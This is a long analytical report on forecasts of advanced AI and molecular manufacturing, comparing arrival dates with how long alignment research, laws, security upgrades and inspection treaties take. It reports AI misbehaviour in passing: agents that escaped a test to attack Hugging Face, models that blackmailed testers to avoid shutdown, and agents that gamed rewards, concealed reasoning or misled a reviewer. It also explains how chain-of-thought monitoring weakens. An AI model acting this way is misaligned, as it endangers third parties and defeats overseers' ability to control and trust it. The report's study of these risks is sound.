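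Critics also doubt that the tests resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites differences that METR itself had listed: a computer can score every task, none involves working with or against other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in a workplace the goal may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

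OpenAI's agents are uneven, succeeding at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. Most of these tests measure coding, so the second figure suggests that a good score on self-contained programming tasks does not fully carry over to a company's own software. The newest models have a related weakness. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's November model as able to solve extremely hard problems but often unable to work out what the user wants.

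METR has begun to test models on longer and more open-ended tasks, which it included in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures matter because a superhuman AI researcher would have to judge which experiments are worth running.

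However, the models are also improving at this work. METR described the best designs of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". This fits an older result noted by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. When METR rated its original tasks for messiness, AI systems did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate. But none of those tasks was as messy as original research, and Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

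Mistakes in METR's timing of tasks probably matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The time horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If the doubling time is four months, an error of that size in the horizons moves a forecast by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, which could also change the doubling time.

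Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal units. Five points at the top of an index may be a larger or smaller real improvement than five at the bottom. Claims that progress has doubled in speed, or that it has slowed, therefore depend partly on the scale, even if the data are correct.

### How much AI speeds up its own development

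The fastest forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research considerably. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but OpenAI's figures are more modest. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That rate is only about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, estimates for leading models since late 2024.

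Meanwhile, the work OpenAI's researchers gave to agents rose elevenfold between May and October, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. If agents greatly accelerated research, this increase should show in the results. It may still show up later, because the average since August 2025 includes many months before the increase, and better research takes time to reach a finished model.

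A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff also suggests a modest effect. To keep their agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. In Cotra's model, progress depends equally on labour and computing power, so a team that lost 40% of its people would work at √0.6, or 77%, of its former speed. If losing the agents would be equally bad, the agents make the team about 1.3 times as fast. The same calculation for computing power gives 1.2. Both answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they imply a much smaller gain than the twelvefold increase in productivity that Anthropic's employees reported.

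Earlier in 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reached a similar figure for the industry. Todd accepted Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, but calculated that overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast because research also needs computing power. His calculation came before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which suggests a much larger effect at that company by October.

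The difference between the companies may be because Anthropic used AI better, or because it was behind and caught up. Naam thinks catching up was a large part of it. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. METR attributed most of it to AI, but its reasons are largely redacted, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

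Even if the effect is large now, it may soon reach a limit. Cotra's formula assumes that additional labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though with diminishing effect. Suppose the two are harder to substitute, and that

rate of algorithmic progress = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*E*),

where *L* is labour and *E* is computing power for experiments, both relative to their old trends. If *E* stays at 1, ten times the labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times in Cotra's formula. No amount of labour can make it more than twice as fast, because researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting for results.

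METR's central estimate is evidence against a limit this low. On Cotra's assumptions, the estimate requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, which the formula allows only if computing power for experiments has also grown faster than its old trend. Tadepalli thinks such growth is likely. At the low end of METR's range, an acceleration of 1.3, algorithms would have to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which the formula allows with four times the labour.

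Research on this question is inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. In one version of its model the two replace each other easily, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, they hardly do.

Another possible limit is the supply of good ideas. OpenAI's researchers told the company that every central idea they could name for training GPT-6 Astra had come from people. Some who worked on the first stage of training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*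 (2026) explains how work that is hard to automate could limit progress, since it takes up a growing share of researchers' time as agents do the rest. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

AI would still progress quickly with a weak feedback loop. Todd thought that existing trends, if they merely continued, would probably lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI research) within three to four years. That is only a few years later than 2027.

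### Slower growth in computing power

Existing trends depend on rapid growth in computing power, and sustaining that growth costs more every year. According to Todd, the price of computing has historically fallen by about 30% a year. At that rate, a company that quadruples its training compute every year, roughly the pace of leading models over the past decade, must spend 4 × 0.7, or 2.8, times as much each year. Its spending will have grown 22-fold after three years and about 170-fold after five. Todd also noted that prices rose 30% over four months in early 2026.

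Companies can keep this up only while investors or customers supply the money, and they also need chips, electricity and buildings. The philosopher Toby Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. Part of his case concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts according to how well it does. This method has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding.

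In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated that companies had already increased the computing power for reinforcement learning about a million-fold. This no more than doubled the cost of training, because reinforcement learning had started as a tiny part of the total. Once it makes up about half of the total, another tenfold increase makes training more than five times as expensive. Ord also estimated that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves results only about as much as letting the finished model do three times as much computation on each problem. If he is right, some of the recent gains came from expanding reinforcement learning while it was still cheap, which companies can largely no longer do.

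How much progress would slow depends on how much of it comes from computing power. Suppose computing power and algorithms each supplied half of the old rate of progress, and AI then doubled the total rate by making algorithms improve three times as fast. If the old rate was 1, algorithms now contribute 1.5 and computing power 0.5. If training compute stopped growing, the rate would fall from 2 to 1.5, which is still faster than before AI helped. But if AI has raised the total only to 1.2, as OpenAI's data suggest, the same halt would reduce it to 0.7, which is below the old rate.

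Ord's argument is therefore strong if OpenAI's experience is typical, and weaker if Anthropic's is. It would become stronger if computing power for experiments stopped growing too, because better algorithms depend on experiments. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports OpenAI's warning that available computing power may increasingly determine how fast its experiments can run. METR tentatively found no serious bottlenecks at Anthropic, but its finding covers only the next 12 months, and most of the slowdown Ord expects would come later.

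### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that although AI capabilities may improve quickly, society will take decades to use them. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. The later stages are usually slower.

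Narayanan and Kapoor give electricity as an example of slow adoption. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around electric power and retrained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted even more slowly where errors can kill people. They cite a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which its developer had reported to be accurate. Researchers who examined its use in hospitals found that it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms.

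Revenue figures from 2026 give this view some support. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion a year, which it calls extraordinarily high for such a young technology but extraordinarily low for systems as capable as their test scores imply. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that another record on METR's chart will not by itself persuade large companies to hand control to AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed guide to when AI will be able to do people's jobs, even when experts have carefully modelled the test tasks on real work.

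Slow adoption would delay mass unemployment, and probably any accident that requires AI to be running hospitals or power grids. It matters much less for hazards that arise inside an AI company. For AI research to be automated, only the laboratory that built the system has to adopt it, and that laboratory has the skill, motive and data to do so at once. The median OpenAI researcher who uses coding agents used about $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time, and no hospital or bank had yet had to decide whether to trust them.

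Narayanan and Kapoor give a further reason to doubt that a laboratory's invention would quickly become a catastrophe. They argue that people can control AI by limiting its power, meaning its ability to change the world, which they distinguish from its intelligence. A very capable system without money, access or permission to act could do much less damage. But the limits have to work, and the Hugging Face attack came from a test that was supposed to be isolated.

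In a joint statement published in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Their disagreement about dates is therefore mostly about how quickly capabilities will grow, which can't be inferred from the slow spread of electricity.

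### Expert panels and prediction platforms

Some of the most distant dates come from organised panels. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

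If it arrives before 2100, the experts' median date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. Quoting 2050 without the "before 2100" condition makes arrival sound more likely than the experts think it is. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so it must reach 50% later than that. This is approximate, because the 80% and 2050 figures are separate medians and may come from different people.

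Prediction platforms give earlier dates. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, had these medians on 26 July 2026:

| Question on Metaculus | Median date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| First "weakly general" AI | August 2028 | About 1,800 |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | About 1,900 |

The weaker milestone requires a single system to pass several tests, including quickly learning an old video game and holding a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. The stronger one also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A system could take over AI research without being able to assemble the car, and long before AI outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and managers, so either achievement might come well after AI becomes dangerous.

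The panels include people from several fields who don't work for AI companies, so their errors may be less alike than those of the small group behind the 2027 forecasts. But most members see no unreleased systems, and both sets of dates predate METR's November assessment. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a good reason to expect earlier dates from the next survey, though Naam and others distrust such results.

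### The record of AI forecasts

AI researchers have often expected too much too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That prediction failed, as did many like it. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, covers 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and there was little agreement within either group.

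Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no support for it. Their own explanation was that the task is unsuited to expert judgement. Experts become accurate when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years gets no feedback until then. The study is a strong reason to distrust predictions that rest on impressions, but it covers few that rest on measured progress, because there was little to measure for most of the period it studied.

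When forecasters began to predict scores on specific tests, they often made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

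Longer forecasts have also moved earlier. In 2022, surveyed AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. The date was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey, a shift of 18 years in about two and a half years. If the researchers could expect the next survey to produce an earlier date again, they should already have moved their forecasts.

People who predicted fast progress have a mixed record. Naam found that the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario greatly overestimated performance on real tasks, but some of its forecasts have held up better. *Comments on “AI 2027”* called it implausible that OpenAI's revenue would reach $140 billion in 2027, since the company did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. In September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The forecast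 could still fail, but revenue would only have to double once more to meet it.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI systems to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that events will have clearly disproved this by the middle of 2027. It still predicts that by early 2027 AI will succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a skilled research engineer, new to the details, a full working day. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of its tasks of four to eight hours, so even this more cautious forecast requires further progress.

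Most of the early dates come from extending measured trends, a method whose record is also disputed. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls that record shaky, while another cites its success with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), American economic growth and the spread of solar panels. Those three trends are famous partly because they lasted. The cruising speed of airliners rose steeply until about 1960, then levelled off because flying faster than sound cost more than most passengers would pay. A trend in AI could end the same way, even if further progress were still physically possible.

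AI forecasters are still in a much better position than Treder and Hanson were with molecular manufacturing, because they can compare their predictions with new results every few months, while nobody could measure how close a nanofactory was. The AI Futures Project did so in December 2025, when it moved its dates later, and again in 2026, when it moved them earlier. Such large changes in a year show how uncertain the dates are, but also that forecasters can use evidence to correct a forecast before its deadline.

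AI also has the commercial support that molecular manufacturing lacked. Companies could profit from the early steps towards an assembler without going any further. A better AI model brings in revenue that its developer can spend on building the next one, and the model can help with the research. The missed nanotechnology dates are therefore weak evidence that AI will take equally long. In both fields, however, nobody has measured how much more progress the hazardous capability requires.

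## How long do the preparations take?

How long it takes to develop a safeguard is easier to study than when a hazard will arrive, because some safeguards are already in use and have recorded start and finish dates. Laws and treaties have the clearest records, and alignment research has the poorest. Its central problem is still unsolved, so the time spent on it so far is only a lower limit on how long the work will take.

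### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

Alignment training at the time depended on people judging a model's answers, which fails once the model is much more capable than its judges. OpenAI therefore planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, run it on a vast scale, and use it to work out how to align more powerful successors. To trust that system, the team would need AI assistants to help people judge difficult answers, and automated searches for bad behaviour and its causes inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught them.

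OpenAI did not explain why this should take four years. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It seems to have based the figure more on how soon the danger might arrive than on how long the work would take.

The team lasted ten months. By May 2024 both leaders had left, and OpenAI had moved the work into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The team, which had about 25 members at the end, never received anything close to the promised share of computing power, according to half a dozen unnamed sources cited in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). They said managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

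One of the sources said nobody had settled whether OpenAI's promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Even the larger amount was only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be less than 1% of the total by the fourth year.

OpenAI's plan was therefore never a test of whether four years of well-funded work would be enough. The four years end in July 2027, and the problem is still unsolved after three years and four months.

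Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that trains a model on people's choices between its answers, took four years and seven months to go from publication to general use. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, published it in June 2017, and OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its paying developers in January 2022. By 2023, OpenAI was saying that the method would not work on superintelligence.

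### Unsolved problems in 2026

Leike moved to Anthropic and by January 2026 was more hopeful than he had ever been. In *Alignment is not solved* he describes how the company measures alignment: one AI system puts the model into tempting situations, and another judges how the model behaves. Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure during 2025. Some earlier models had blackmailed people in tests to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic added a modest amount of training material aimed at such behaviour, it fell almost to zero in tests.

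But Leike wrote that this was alignment in "easy mode", because researchers can still read and understand what the models produce. He said the harder problem of aligning models whose work people no longer understand was unsolved. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 studying difficult tasks with no clear right answer, but it had made little progress and did not really know why.

OpenAI's chief scientist was more pessimistic in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He describes two ways to train a model to behave well, each with a known weakness. Developers can reward good behaviour, but the model may behave differently in situations training did not cover. They can also build on good examples in the text a model first learns from, but later training on very hard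 goals can teach the model to bend its principles. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking into computers they should not have accessed.

Pachocki doubts that researchers will soon find a satisfactory theory of how models carry their training into new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. In the meantime, OpenAI relies on monitoring, mainly by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. He reports that this safeguard is getting less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, are better at controlling what they write in it, and can do more without writing anything down. A safeguard that works today may therefore need replacing, so a plan that allows time only for building the first working version is too short.

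Other assessments from 2026 also describe partial progress. The March blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In November, Christiano called the available fixes "promising but partial" in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). His host's summary of the lectures adds that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

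The same month, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of them think the problem can be fixed and others want training to stop. The sources are anonymous, but their complaints about models that game their rewards and conceal their reasoning match what Pachocki and Christiano say under their own names.

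Neither Leike nor Pachocki estimates how many more years the work will take. Companies can repair particular failures much faster. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and restored limited access. This kind of repair can start only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable when the failure is small.

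### Automated alignment research

OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on AI systems to do most of the alignment research. In August 2026, researchers from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, published a test of how well AI systems can do part of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery, inventing facts, seeking power, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

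For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to behave better. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitoring system checked the code, and the agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

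The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

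The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods also improved the models' results on tests the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another experiment, agents spent a week on each of two much larger models and reduced all ten failures at the same time.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because people could not revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts, so some of the agents' apparent advantage is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging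 the model's abilities, which made the agents' task easier. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours.

Running the AI cost about $4 an hour per agent, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results, but they still drew on earlier human work. On flattery, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and in a single trial without the survey of earlier research, their results fell by nearly a third.

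In the experiment closest to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. A weaker AI system can apparently do much of the known alignment work on a stronger one in days. But Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on that same kind of audit, so the comparison may overstate how well it did.

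The study shows that agents can shorten work when somebody has already defined the failure and built a quick test for it. Superintelligence alignment includes much work that does not meet these conditions. Suppose the whole job takes four years, and half of that time is spent on failures that researchers can already measure. If agents do that half twenty times faster, the job still takes 2.1 years.

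Slow tests would reduce the gain further. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an agent works on something for days. In the study, five agents working in parallel made 150 attempts in about two days. If each attempt needed three days of observation, the same five agents would need 90 days. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment might improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

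The other difficulty is that the agents sometimes cheat. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In most cases the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. These agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. On open-ended research, a more determined agent could produce plausible but wrong conclusions, and people might have no test that exposes them.

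A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* adds that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake. Leike would address the weaknesses of automated researchers by having them try many things, filter the findings and replicate the important ones. But replication by the same model would not remove an error that all its copies share.

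An informal poll that Leike mentions gives a rough estimate of how much AI had shortened alignment research by the end of 2025. Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If the tools were worth that many staff, they made the remaining staff 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive, and a four-year job would take between 3 and 3.6 years. The agents available in August 2026 can do more, but nobody has measured their effect on the whole field.

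### Legislation

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case of a comprehensive AI law. Its duties start in stages.

| Stage | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – |
| Negotiators agree on a text | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Duties start for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
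| Duties start for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties. Passing the law took less than half the total time. The rest went to writing the standards and giving companies time to adapt.

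The duties most relevant to catastrophic risk took effect sooner. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The EU's governments included such rules in their version of December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, and a revised form applied from August 2025. That took two years and eight months, and would probably have taken longer if the EU had not already been working on the law.

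American states have moved faster with narrower laws. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect 22 months later, in January 2027. It requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's similar law took effect 23 months after the February 2024 introduction of an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. In Illinois, audits of AI developers begin in 2028.

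A company can publish a safety plan without any new science. An audit requires people who can test a powerful model and a standard to judge it by. A November 2026 opinion article in Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper, argues that credible evaluation takes years to set up and that governments should not wait until the dangerous capabilities are obvious. A law that required proof of alignment would be even harder to put into practice, because companies could not comply until alignment research succeeded. The time needed for research and the time needed for regulation would then partly add up instead of running side by side.

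State laws may not last either. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that President Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI. His government has chosen a voluntary arrangement in which developers let US intelligence agencies examine powerful models before release. Such an arrangement can start within weeks, but companies can leave it just as quickly.

### Security

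Safeguards fail if someone can steal a model and remove them, or if AI agents can escape the systems that contain them. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, set out five levels of protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model. The highest level is meant to withstand the most capable states, and the researchers thought reaching it would take years of substantial further investment.

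Replacing public-key encryption shows how long it can take to change security across an economy. In December 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to propose methods that would resist quantum computers. It published the first finished standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months later. American plans would phase out the old methods by 2035, about 19 years after the process began.

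Organisations that control their own software moved sooner. The messaging service Signal introduced quantum-resistant protection in 2023, before the standards were final. An AI company can likewise change its own systems without waiting for the rest of the economy, but it still depends on chips, operating systems and networks that other companies make.

Hospitals, banks and power companies are more like the rest of the economy. The Daily Maverick article says Britain's cyber agency has reported a marked rise in attacks assisted by AI agents since September, and that many of the weaknesses are familiar. Engineers know how to fix those, but many organisations have not done so. Pachocki writes that there is now a "narrow window" in which to use the best models to secure critical systems. AI can find and repair flaws faster than people, which should shorten the technical work, but a hospital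 still has to test a repair before installing it on equipment that keeps patients alive.

### Verifying an international agreement

An agreement to limit AI development would need a way for countries to check on each other. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the chips in one are training a forbidden model or serving customers, and countries will not want inspectors to see their secrets.

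The United States and the Soviet Union began the START talks on long-range nuclear weapons in June 1982. They signed a treaty with detailed inspections in July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994, twelve and a half years after the talks began. The Soviet side had walked out for more than a year, and the collapse of the Soviet Union delayed ratification. Talks on its successor, New START, began in May 2009, and that treaty was in force by February 2011, only 21 months later. By then the United States and Russia had years of experience inspecting each other, and the new treaty adapted the old procedures.

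AI has no such procedures to adapt, so its position is closer to that of 1982. Preparations could go faster because a small number of companies make the most advanced chips, and governments that were frightened enough might settle in months what diplomats normally argue over for years. But fear would do much less to speed up a check that relies on new security features in chips, because manufacturers would have to design and produce the new chips and data centres would have to replace their old ones.

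### Defences against molecular manufacturing

Drexler proposed several defences in *Engines of Creation*. Researchers would experiment with assemblers inside sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that could send out information but no material and would destroy their contents if anyone broke in. Other assemblers would have built-in limits that stopped them from copying themselves freely. "Active shields", swarms of defensive machines that would work like white blood cells, would fight dangerous replicators that got loose or that an enemy released.

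Nobody has built any of these, and the shields and sealed laboratories would need assemblers. Drexler's plan therefore depended on a group of trustworthy countries developing assemblers first and using their lead to build the shields.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, has a scenario on its website in which that plan fails. A Japanese laboratory builds the first device for positioning molecules and keeps its methods secret, and European and American programmes soon follow. Military planners find more and more ways for the leader to strike first, while defences "seem possible in principle, but not in time". The scenario is fiction and doesn't estimate how long a shield would take, but its authors evidently expected weapons to be ready before the defences.

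The institute also wrote guidelines for developers, which began at a workshop in February 1999. It published a version about 16 months later, in June 2000, and subsequently revised it. Under the guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discourage designs that could evolve, and recommend error-free copying of a machine's instructions and ways to trace any system that replicates. They remained voluntary, and since nobody has built a replicator of this kind, no developer has had to choose between following them and getting ahead of a rival.

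In *Molecular Manufacturing* (Federation of American Scientists, 2003), Phoenix argues that the safest course may be a single international development programme that would distribute the technology widely, with technical limits on its use. He thought the necessary international administration might take more than a decade to design, fund and create, and that the development programme would have to begin even sooner. A country that already had its own programme would be less willing to join.

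He urged haste partly because the cost might fall. In 2003 he thought success might require billions of dollars and several years of work, but that ten years later it might cost only $100 million. Many countries and companies could then afford it, and it would be almost impossible to control. He also expected a nanofactory to follow soon after the first assembler, which would leave no time for negotiations.

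His forecast of 10 to 30 years meant the work was already urgent, because an administration that took more than ten years to set up would miss the earliest date even if governments began at once. To be ready by the latest date, 2033, they would have had to begin by 2023. No government has started, and the cheap way to build a nanofactory has not appeared either.

The record of international scientific projects suggests that "more than a decade" was a reasonable guess with a wide margin of error. European governments took less than three years to create the physics laboratory CERN, from a meeting in December 1951 to its founding in September 1954. The fusion project ITER took almost 22 years, from its proposal at a summit in November 1985 to its treaty's entry into force in October 2007. Unlike CERN and ITER, Phoenix's administration would also have had to stop its members from running their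 own programmes.

### Preparation times against arrival dates

The table below assumes that new work starts at the end of November 2026 and takes as long as the earlier case did. For AI, the short date is the end of 2027, when the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher to exist, and the long date is 2050, the expert panel's median for AGI if it arrives this century. For molecular manufacturing, the short date is 2035, based on Hanson's shorter estimate if AI speeds up the work tenfold, and the long date is 2110, Snodin's median if the technology is possible. A "yes" means that the measure would be in place by that date, but it might not work.

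| Preparation | Time needed | Record or guess | Ready | By the short date? | By the long date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing one known, measurable failure in a small AI model | Up to 2 days | Record | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| A new alignment method like learning from human feedback | 4 years 7 months | Record | Mid-2031 | No | Yes |
| Aligning superintelligence | 4 years from July 2023 | Guess, and still unsolved | July 2027 at best | Only if the guess is right | Yes, even if it takes six times as long |
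| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months | Record, with the start date set by law | January 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois's audits | – | Start date set by law | 2028 | No | Yes |
| The EU's high-risk duties | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months | Record so far, with start dates set by law | December 2027 and August 2028 | The first part, by a few weeks | Yes |
| A new law as broad as the EU's | About 7 years | Guess from that record | 2033–2034 | No | Yes |
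| A change in security as wide as the new encryption | About 19 years | Record for the standards, target for the rest | About 2045 | No | Yes, narrowly |
| An inspection treaty that needs new methods | 12½ years | Record from nuclear arms | 2039 | No | Yes |
| An inspection treaty that adapts existing methods | 21 months | Record from nuclear arms | August 2028 | No | Yes |
| Voluntary nanotechnology guidelines | 16 months | Record for the drafting | 2000 | Yes | Yes |
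| International administration of nanotechnology | More than 10 years | Guess | After 2036 | No | Yes |
| Active shields against replicators | Unknown | – | Only after molecular manufacturing exists | No | No |

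## Does safety work done years in advance help?

A new alignment method or inspection treaty begun in late 2026 would probably miss a deadline at the end of 2027, though it might have met it if begun in 2015. But an early start helps only if people can do useful work before they know what the technology will look like.

### The case for waiting

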